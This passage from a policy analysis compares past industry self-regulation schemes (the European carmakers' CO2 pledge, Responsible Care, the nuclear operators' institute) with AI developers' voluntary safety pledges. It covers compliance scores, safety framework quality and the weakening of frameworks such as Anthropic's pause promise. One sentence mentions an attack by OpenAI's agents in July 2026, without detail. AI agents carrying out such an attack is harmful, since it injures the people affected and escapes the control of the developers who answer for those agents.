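It then fell by 14.6 grams over the next three years. The financial crisis and government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars caused some of this, but the crisis does not seem to explain the whole fall. In 2008, when emissions from all new cars fell by 5.2 grams, average engine power stayed the same and weight fell only slightly, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), a summary of the official data, so people had not simply switched to small cars. The Commission thought that manufacturers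 might have begun preparing for the new law.

The Korean makers' record suggests that an interim target can help when it is hard enough that companies might miss it. In 2003 they were about 9 grams above the range they had to reach in 2004, and the Commission warned that their failure could endanger the whole approach. In 2004 their average fell by 11 grams to 167.5, which was inside the range. By 2009 they were the closest of the three associations to the final target. They may have been about to improve anyway, but they were also the only group embarrassed by how far they were from the interim target.

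### What the law added

The voluntary agreement had set one average for all of ACEA's members together, while the binding rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), assigned a limit to each manufacturer. Suppose two manufacturers of equal size start at 185 grams. If one cuts its average to 140 and the other does nothing, their joint average is 162.5, which was ACEA's figure for 2003. From that number alone, an outsider could not tell whether every company was halfway to 140 grams or half the companies were free riding. The World Resources Institute complained in *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* that the public could not see how the costs fell on individual members.

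The new law required the Commission to publish each manufacturer's results. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, a manufacturer whose fleet exceeded its limit had to pay for every car it registered.

The threat of law was therefore real, but the law came slowly and was fairly lenient. The limits averaged 130 grams and applied to 65% of each fleet in 2012 and to all of it only from 2015. The European Union's own goal had been 120 grams by 2012, and the Commission admitted in 2010 that the Union would probably miss it. A carmaker that ignored the 1998 agreement would have owed nothing until 14 years after the industry signed it. Companies that expect this much delay have less reason to keep their word in the meantime.

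It's also unclear how much of the improvement the pledge caused. The Commission and the industry attributed nearly all of it to technology rather than to changes in customer demand. But carmakers also develop more efficient engines without pledges, and the agreement covered almost every carmaker in the market, so there were few others to compare them with.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

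The American chemical industry created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 because the public had stopped telling its companies apart. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the programme.

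The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. Six codes set out more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to waste reduction, but didn't cover how much companies polluted. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying its size. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices.

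Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Instead of expelling companies, it held thousands of meetings a year, where they could exchange advice and embarrass those that lagged behind.

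King and Lenox describe two ways such a programme might turn out. Companies may learn from one another, come to share higher standards and dislike being last among their peers. Or bad performers may join because membership makes them look like good ones, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If every company can display the same logo, customers and neighbours find it harder to tell which of them is dangerous.

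### Comparing members with non-members

Responsible Care is the only one of these four arrangements that researchers could test against a large group of similar companies outside it. But comparing members' pollution with everyone else's wouldn't show whether the programme helps, because members may have been dirtier or cleaner to begin with. Dirty companies may be more likely to join, which could hide a real benefit, or clean companies may join to show off, which could make the programme look effective even if it does nothing.

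King and Lenox examined which companies joined and how the programme affected their behaviour. Lenox reported in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that members improved more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and product. Comparing improvement instead of pollution levels avoids penalising members for having started out dirtier, but the comparison could still be biased if companies joined because they expected to have trouble cleaning up.

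Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied this with a larger dataset of 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but don't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. One of these was based on the company's other plants.

For example, two similar plants in Ohio might belong to different companies, one with factories elsewhere that give it strong reasons to join Responsible Care and one without such factories. The first plant enters the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. If it then pollutes less than the second, the programme is probably the cause.

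Plants in Responsible Care released an estimated 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. The method could make the programme look worse than it was, because trouble at a company's other factories could also take money and attention away from the plant in Ohio. But two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme had reduced members' pollution in its first decade.

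The same two economists found a better result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and makes the news, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, a code without sanctions can help companies do what is already in their interest but does little about free riding.

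### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the industry was replacing its old codes. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that members now had a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 members also had to be certified by an outside auditor.

King later took a more favourable view of the programme, reporting in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect. Participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems, and these systems were reducing toxic waste. This doesn't show that the auditors caused the improvement, because a company that has already decided to clean up may also be quicker to install a management system and pass an audit.

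An audit of compliance can also fail to show whether a commitment achieves its purpose. A certifier can confirm that a factory has a waste-reduction plan and that staff follow it, even if the factory's emissions stay the same. The White House Accord's audits of AI companies could have the same weakness.

Responsible Care does seem to have helped its members financially. King also reported that it had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry. Barnett and King found that the programme reduced how much harm to a participant's reputation spread to the wider industry. Members benefited from this, but it may also have weakened the programme, because companies have less reason to police each other when one company's accident does less harm to the rest.

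### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident brought public hostility and stricter rules for every American nuclear operator, including those with good records. Within the year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants. Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute is called *Hostages of Each Other* because each operator's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country.

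INPO sent teams to inspect each plant rather than relying on companies to grade themselves. The teams, which included experienced staff from other operators, watched people at work, compared what they saw with the institute's standards and gave the plant an overall rating. The institute kept its ratings from the public but showed them to the chief executives of all the operators when they met. A chief executive whose plant had done badly therefore faced peers who knew its rating and knew that an accident there could close their own plants.

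A poor rating also had a financial cost, because the industry's insurer took the institute's ratings into account. If these pressures failed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could order an operator to shut one down.

Under Responsible Care in the 1990s, a company whose operators neglected control-room alarms would have been the only one to know, and it could still have reported good progress. Under the nuclear arrangement, when visiting engineers find such neglect, the company's chief executive learns of it, followed by its peers and its insurer. If the company still does nothing, the institute can go to the NRC. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice. The NRC carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

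The institute made only two referrals in two decades. The threat of referral may have worked well enough that it seldom had to be carried out, but the institute may also have been reluctant to report its members. The number of referrals therefore doesn't show how strict the inspectors were.

Nuclear safety in the United States improved considerably after 1979, and Rees gives the institute much of the credit. The institute's contribution is hard to isolate because every American operator joined, which left no non-members to compare. The NRC was also tightening its own rules during the same years, and operators had strong reasons to run their plants better, since a reactor shut down for repairs earns nothing.

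The operators also had an advantage that few industries share, because they barely competed for customers. In the institute's early years, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies with state-regulated prices, so an operator in Illinois lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to train its staff, and could treat an inspector from a neighbouring company more as a colleague than a rival.

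### How the four arrangements differ

| | Paris Agreement | Carmakers' agreement | Responsible Care before certification | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties measured | National emissions | Grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre | Management practices, by self-assessment | Plant performance, by inspection |
| Shared fate | All suffer from warming, but unequally and slowly | A common law if the industry failed | A damaged reputation after a major accident | Stricter rules or closure after an accident anywhere |
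| Sanctions | None | None before the 2009 law | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs, referral to the regulator |
| Threat of law | No authority above the parties | Real, but years away | General environmental law, with no link to the codes | A regulator able to shut plants |
| Result | Latest round barely changed projected warming | About 73% of the promised cut by European makers | No reduction in pollution relative to non-members; fewer accidents | Large safety gains, of uncertain cause |

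Good measurement was not enough to make the parties keep their promises or promise more. The carmakers had the best data, and everyone could see for years that they were falling behind. Countries publish detailed figures on their emissions, but their latest round of pledges barely lowered the projected temperature. Players in the experiments modelled on the Paris Agreement likewise could see exactly what others did and still promised little.

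The regulator seems to have mattered more. The European makers' emissions fell fastest after the Commission announced a law, and the nuclear institute could call on an agency with the power to close plants. But four arrangements can't prove a general rule, especially well-known ones picked for their design. They differ in technology, number of parties and decade, among other things. The nuclear operators had inspections, shared fate, financial pressure, a strong regulator and little competition all at once, so it's impossible to tell from their success which of these was necessary.

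### What AI developers have and lack

AI developers have one clear advantage over most of these groups, which is that there are few of them. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, while some 180 chemical companies and nearly every country joined older pledges. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that cooperation is easier in small groups, where one or two members may gain enough from the common benefit to contribute more than their share. DuPont was in this position in the chemical industry because it was so large that it suffered much of the harm from the industry's bad reputation, and a leading AI lab may be in the same position.

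AI developers are also exposed, to some extent, to each other's failures. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 contributed to Amodei's call for the entire industry to slow down, and the Accord that followed also covered five other companies. A disaster caused by one developer's model could bring restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure might only send that developer's customers to a rival. Nuclear operators in the 1980s could not take customers from a plant that had an embarrassing year.

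The AI pledges measure progress more as Responsible Care did than as the carmakers' agreement did, since the December milestones also track activity instead of results. Developers have no equivalent of grams per kilometre. The carmakers used essentially the same test for over a decade and needed only a 0.7% correction, whereas AI companies' tests can become too easy within a year as models improve. A 2030 target based on 2026 tests might therefore measure very little by then.

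Sanctions are the main thing missing from the joint AI pledges. The Accord's vague mention of future legislation is a weaker threat than the one European carmakers faced from 1999, and even that threat took ten years to lead to a law.

Companies could supply some of the missing parts themselves. They could publish results for each developer separately, as the European regulation required of carmakers, and set interim targets that a developer would miss if it were on course to miss the final one. They could let their insurers see the findings of outside evaluators. The AI standards body that the industry is planning could inspect its members instead of collecting their self-assessments. But developers would be reluctant to let rivals' engineers in, and the body could not refer an uncooperative member to anyone unless a government gave some agency the power to act.

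## How far AI companies have kept their pledges

On average, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had public evidence of keeping about half of their promises. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 eventually published the safety framework they had promised. Outside researchers had to calculate both figures because neither pledge put anyone in charge of checking compliance. The figures are reasonable evidence of compliance but do little to show that the pledges changed what companies did.

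### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on the eight White House commitments. They broke each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no items, using its own wording, and wrote a test for each item so that vague promises could be scored. A company passed an item if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

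The assessment had 30 items and required 480 scoring decisions. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

One item comes from the companies' promise to "work toward information sharing" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. To pass, a company had to share non-public information with other companies, mainly for the sake of safety. Sharing within a commercial partnership didn't count.

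- Amazon passed because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that helps its members share such information.
- Adobe failed. It works with other companies on labelling AI-generated content, but the researchers found no sign that this involved anything beyond public information.
- Meta claimed to have kept the promise by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers rejected that argument because the material was public. Meta still passed, presumably because it also belongs to the Forum.

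Nine of the 16 companies passed this item. Amazon passed because it belonged to the Forum, which exists to share information, but nobody outside the Forum saw what Amazon had shared or how quickly.

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 items it passed. OpenAI scored highest, passing 25 items (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, passing four (13.3%). The average score was 53.3%.

### The best and worst commitments

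| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 |

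The top score, for marking audio and image output, is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full credit by default to companies that make no audio or image models and so have nothing to mark. Anthropic earned four of its 24 passes this way. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% and lists eleven companies with a score of zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. But its detailed scores, used in the table above, give Palantir full marks, which leaves ten zeros and raises the average to 22.9%, still the lowest for any commitment.

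A company that scores zero here may still protect its weights. Detailed descriptions of security measures can help thieves, and some of these companies hardly develop models of their own. Still, at least one company publicly met each of the three security items, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

### Early signatories and Forum members

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so the first group's extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better than the second group's.

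Forum membership separates the companies even more sharply. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored at least 66.7%, while the best of the other ten, IBM, scored 53.3%. All six were also among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored only 36.7%, below the average for the September group, so signing early doesn't seem to explain the members' higher scores.

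Forum members scored about 34 percentage points higher than non-members, but this does not show that peer contact in the Forum improved their behaviour. Belonging to the Forum directly helps a company pass two of the 30 items, though the gap is still about 30 points without them. The members are also mostly large developers with the staff to run safety programmes and write about them, and they might have scored just as well without the Forum.

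### What public evidence misses

The companies' own accounts are more favourable. For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Inflection declined to comment. The other six said that both staff and outsiders probed their models for flaws, and the magazine rated their progress on testing as "good".

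Wang and colleagues' average for red-teaming was 35%, and much of the apparent conflict with the magazine's findings comes from which companies they scored. The six that replied to the magazine averaged 67%, while the other ten averaged 17%.

The rest of the difference shows the limits of public evidence. Amazon and Microsoft were among the six that reported using outside testers, yet neither passed Wang and colleagues' item on external red-teaming. The researchers found no relevant public evidence for Amazon, so it scored the same as a company that had done nothing. Amazon may have done the work without publishing it, or described something to the magazine that wouldn't have passed.

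Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues generally took companies' descriptions of their own work at face value, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta passed the item on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

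Companies could fix part of this with little effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that after six months, signatories publish a report explaining what they did about each commitment. Anthropic already has a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions. The researchers praise the page but point out that it doesn't prove Anthropic met their standard.

### Who published a framework for Paris

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Checking this required no rubric, but exactly how many met the deadline is less certain than how many published at all.

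| Outcome | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework, probably on time | 10 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Full framework, late or probably late | 2 | Nvidia, xAI |
| A different document | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The first two rows combine an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which counted 12 frameworks by December 2025. The early list included xAI's framework only as a draft, and xAI didn't release the final version until August 2025, six months after the summit. Nvidia's framework was still missing from the list when METR had added the other eleven, so it was probably late too. Nvidia had less time, though,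 because it was one of four companies that signed after the Seoul meeting.

Researchers disagree about how many companies never published a safety framework because they disagree about whether to count IBM's and Samsung's documents. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts neither document and says that eight of the 20 signatories broke their promise, including all three from China. Other researchers name only the six companies in the last row.

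The total of 12 also overstates the deadline's effect, because some companies had a framework long before it. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), four companies had published one by September 2024, and 13 of the 16 original signatories had not. Seven of those 13 eventually did, possibly because of the deadline, and the other six never did.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

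*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework got 0% if it didn't mention the practice, 25% if it gave sparse details, 50% if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

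One criterion is having an executive in charge of risk, and the median score on it was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without explaining it.

| Area | Median | Best company | All the best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
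| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere and Anthropic both kept their promise to publish a framework, but Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%, and Anthropic scored about four times as much. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, even though the Seoul text called for them to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

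Some of the scores are low because the standard draws on nuclear and aviation companies, which have had decades to develop their practices. The last column is a fairer comparison because it uses only what AI companies have already put in writing. It shows that a company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A second round of pledges could therefore have asked for much more while requiring only provisions that at least one company had already adopted.

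G42's third-place ranking, with 24%, needs some caution because all the researchers did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write its framework, as they disclose. The scoring also rewards companies for describing a process, whether or not the process is good. A company could earn points for a clear threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

A framework also does not show what a company does in practice. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Conversely, a company with careful engineers but little paperwork could be safer than its score suggests.

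### Grades for the companies themselves

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses practices such as safety testing and whistleblower protection, as well as documents. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in up to six areas, based on 37 indicators. The overall grade is an average.

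| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Answered the Institute's survey | Published a Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | D | No | Yes, late |
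| DeepSeek | F | D | No | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | No | No |

The four companies that probably met the Seoul deadline rank highest. xAI eventually published a framework, but the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure linking its risk thresholds to model release decisions.

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one received a higher grade and four received lower ones. The lower grades don't prove that the companies' conduct deteriorated, because the new edition added indicators on military use and on responses to safety incidents, and one of the seven experts was new to the panel. The experts also decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

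The index doesn't measure compliance directly. Cumming (2025) announced the December edition under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, but a company can get a poor grade for failing to do things it never promised. A few indicators in the July edition cover specific pledges, including the Seoul commitments. Others cover whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice.

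The survey brings in some information that companies hadn't published, but the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. The institute also leaves out some important subjects, such as how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose that information.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

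Even a complete record of compliance wouldn't show what the pledges achieved. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was unclear what the White House commitments had changed and whether companies would have taken the same measures without them. The later study by Wang and colleagues, which Bommasani co-authored, doesn't resolve the question either.

The study's method illustrates this problem, because the researchers searched for what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, although the first companies signed in July. Some of the evidence is even older. Adobe passed the item on developing standards with industry peers partly because it had founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019. Adobe was already doing what it promised, like the hypothetical lab B, which promised to spend less on testing than it already spent.

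All 16 companies passed the item on reporting what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the item on sharing non-public information with the government, and no company had a sustained programme that met the test for helping citizens understand the technology. So the companies did best on a promise that served their own interests, much as the chemical companies in Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution.

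Comparing signatories with companies that never signed would help show whether the pledges change what companies do, as it did in the chemical industry, but few similar AI companies haven't signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments and, according to Stelling and colleagues, haven't published frameworks. The three Chinese companies that did sign haven't published frameworks either, so this isn't evidence that the pledge made a difference. China's regulations or business customs could explain all five cases.

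A before-and-after comparison would be more practical. If each company listed its existing safety practices on the day it signed, outsiders could see a year later which practices were new. They couldn't rule out other causes for the changes, such as more dangerous models or approaching laws, but they could stop crediting pledges for work companies had already done.

### What the date added

The Seoul deadline made missed pledges easy to identify. Mistral promised a framework by February 2025 and still lacked a full one in June 2026. It is harder to tell whether Microsoft broke its White House pledge on external testing, because the pledge doesn't specify how much testing is required or by when.

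There is less evidence that the deadline made companies more likely to comply. Publishing a document is easier than securing model weights, so a success rate of 12 in 20 can't be compared directly with an average score of 53%. The same companies also did well under both pledges. All six Forum members published frameworks. Of the four other companies that signed both texts, Cohere published one, Nvidia probably published late, and IBM and Inflection never published one. The deadline seems to have worked best on companies already inclined to cooperate.

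It also did nothing to improve the quality of companies' frameworks, since a company could satisfy it with one that scored 8%. The White House Accord's December milestones have the same weakness.

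## Whether safety frameworks have tightened or loosened

A company can rewrite its safety framework after publishing it, and the framework's review clause allows the company to tighten or loosen its terms. Seven of the twelve companies with frameworks have published at least two versions. Three-quarters of their material changes to existing promises weakened, removed or relocated them, although the companies also added many new promises. The most important retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models later that year, and their frameworks seem to have required only part of this.

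### Comparing two versions of a promise

The count comes from *Silent Revision*, for which Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. Zhu recorded 710 "commitment instances" in total, counting a commitment again each time its company revised the framework.

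A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Renumbering a threshold was not material, but removing a figure from it was. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the rates of 2020–2024. The 2025 version has only "from historical rates", so outsiders have no number to check.

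Under the rules, commitments that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weakened. Excluding them lowers the share counted as weakened from 75% to 70%.

### What the count shows

In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or relocated. The last two columns give the share of material changes, including additions, that the company's account of the revision did not fully identify or did not identify at all.

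| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified | Not identified at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
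| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The older versions of the safety frameworks contained 536 commitments. About 43% of these became weaker, about 43% stayed the same and 14% became stronger. Of the 306 material changes, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment.

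The companies also added 173 commitments. Together with the strengthened ones, that makes about 250 changes for the better and 230 for the worse, but this does not by itself show that the frameworks improved on balance. A third of the additions came from Meta's 2026 revision, and the count for Naver is too high because only a summary of its first version is available in English. Counting changes also gives a promise to publish a report the same weight as a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

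Two of the larger revisions went against the trend. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Meta strengthened 13 and weakened 11. But one that Meta weakened was central. Its instruction for a model that crossed the "high" risk threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The two versions are closer than those phrases suggest, because the old text also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one still forbids external release without strong evidence that safeguards have done so.

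### What the companies told their readers

OpenAI's revision illustrates the last two columns of the table. In April 2025, the company replaced the beta version of its framework, which dated from December 2023. Of the beta's 41 commitments, OpenAI weakened or removed 30, strengthened two and left nine without material change. It also added ten, making 42 material changes in all. Its changelog had twelve items. Zhu asked whether someone who read only OpenAI's account would learn of each change and its direction.

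- For 18 changes, the answer was yes.
- For 14, OpenAI mentioned the commitment or its general type without saying what had happened to it.
- For ten, there was no such mention. The beta had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to OpenAI's models. In version 2 only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the twelve items mentions the change.

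The strict rate counts partial mentions and omissions as unannounced, giving 24 out of 42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only omissions, giving 10 out of 42, or 24%. Across the 392 material changes in the eight revisions with a company account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it changed this to every twelve. In its changelog, it described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the reviews would be half as frequent.

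Companies were less likely to be clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict rule, they failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient rule, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies alluded to both kinds of change about equally often. Zhu does not treat the difference in clarity as proof of concealment, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what is new.

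A company can avoid the problem by publishing a redline, a copy of the document that marks every change. Anthropic has done this for five of its revisions, though not for its largest, version 3.0. By contrast, Meta replaced its framework file in March 2025 without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most advanced ones.

### How reliable the coding is

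Only Zhu checked the classifications by hand. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and then did all the independent checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. This creates a possible conflict of interest, although the assessment of Anthropic's revisions was unfavorable.

The checks found good agreement on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. On that question, two further Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's judgments, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether an announcement was partial or full.

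The lenient rate is the least stable figure. It fell from 53% to 30% when disputed cases were re-examined, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding about direction is more robust. In a sample of 50 cases, the share of weakenings was 77% and 78% under the two other models' coding, compared with 85% under Zhu's. But both models applied rules Zhu wrote, so a human team with a different definition of weakening might get a different result.

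### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has the longest record of revisions. Its first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training larger models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures could not keep up. Some changes since then have tightened the policy and others have loosened it.

| Version | Date | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | If required safeguards are missing, Anthropic will "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime; full assessments at intervals of up to six months instead of three |
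| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for weapons development; no more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations; regular risk reports and published safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may always choose to pause; more power for its Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews; revised capability thresholds |

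Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained a firm promise to pause training in some cases. If a model in training reached capabilities that required the company's stricter security standard, Anthropic would pause until it had put that standard in place. The next version, 3.0 (2026), makes delay depend on the state of competition among AI developers. Its conditions for delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

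Suppose Anthropic has built such a model and can't yet make a strong argument that it is safe.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- If every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic's promise to match them applies.
- If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies and Anthropic may go ahead.

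The third situation is probably the most likely in a close race, and it is also where a pause would do most to stop free riding on safety from spreading. If Anthropic relied heavily on the argument that rivals were already creating similar risks, it would still have to publish an analysis of its competitors, explain what it had done to encourage regulation, and get explicit approval from its board and the Trust.

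The same document does have two elements of a ratchet. Anthropic promises that its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons will stay "equally or more robust". It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and that it could introduce at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. But the board can change the whole policy after consulting the Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect.

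### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the matter, partly because newer models were available by the time the trials ended. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For example, a RAND report described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

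The first reason justifies clearer thresholds or better tests, but it doesn't explain why a delay should depend on what competitors do. Anthropic bases that condition on the collective action problem of pausing alone, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies as the company's main justification. Anthropic also said it had not yet faced this situation, which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause alone.

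Anthropic considers the earlier versions of its safety framework a partial success because they led it to build better filters against weapons questions, and because OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. If Anthropic's example did help to spread safety frameworks, other developers may follow its retreat too. thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any lab's safety promises.

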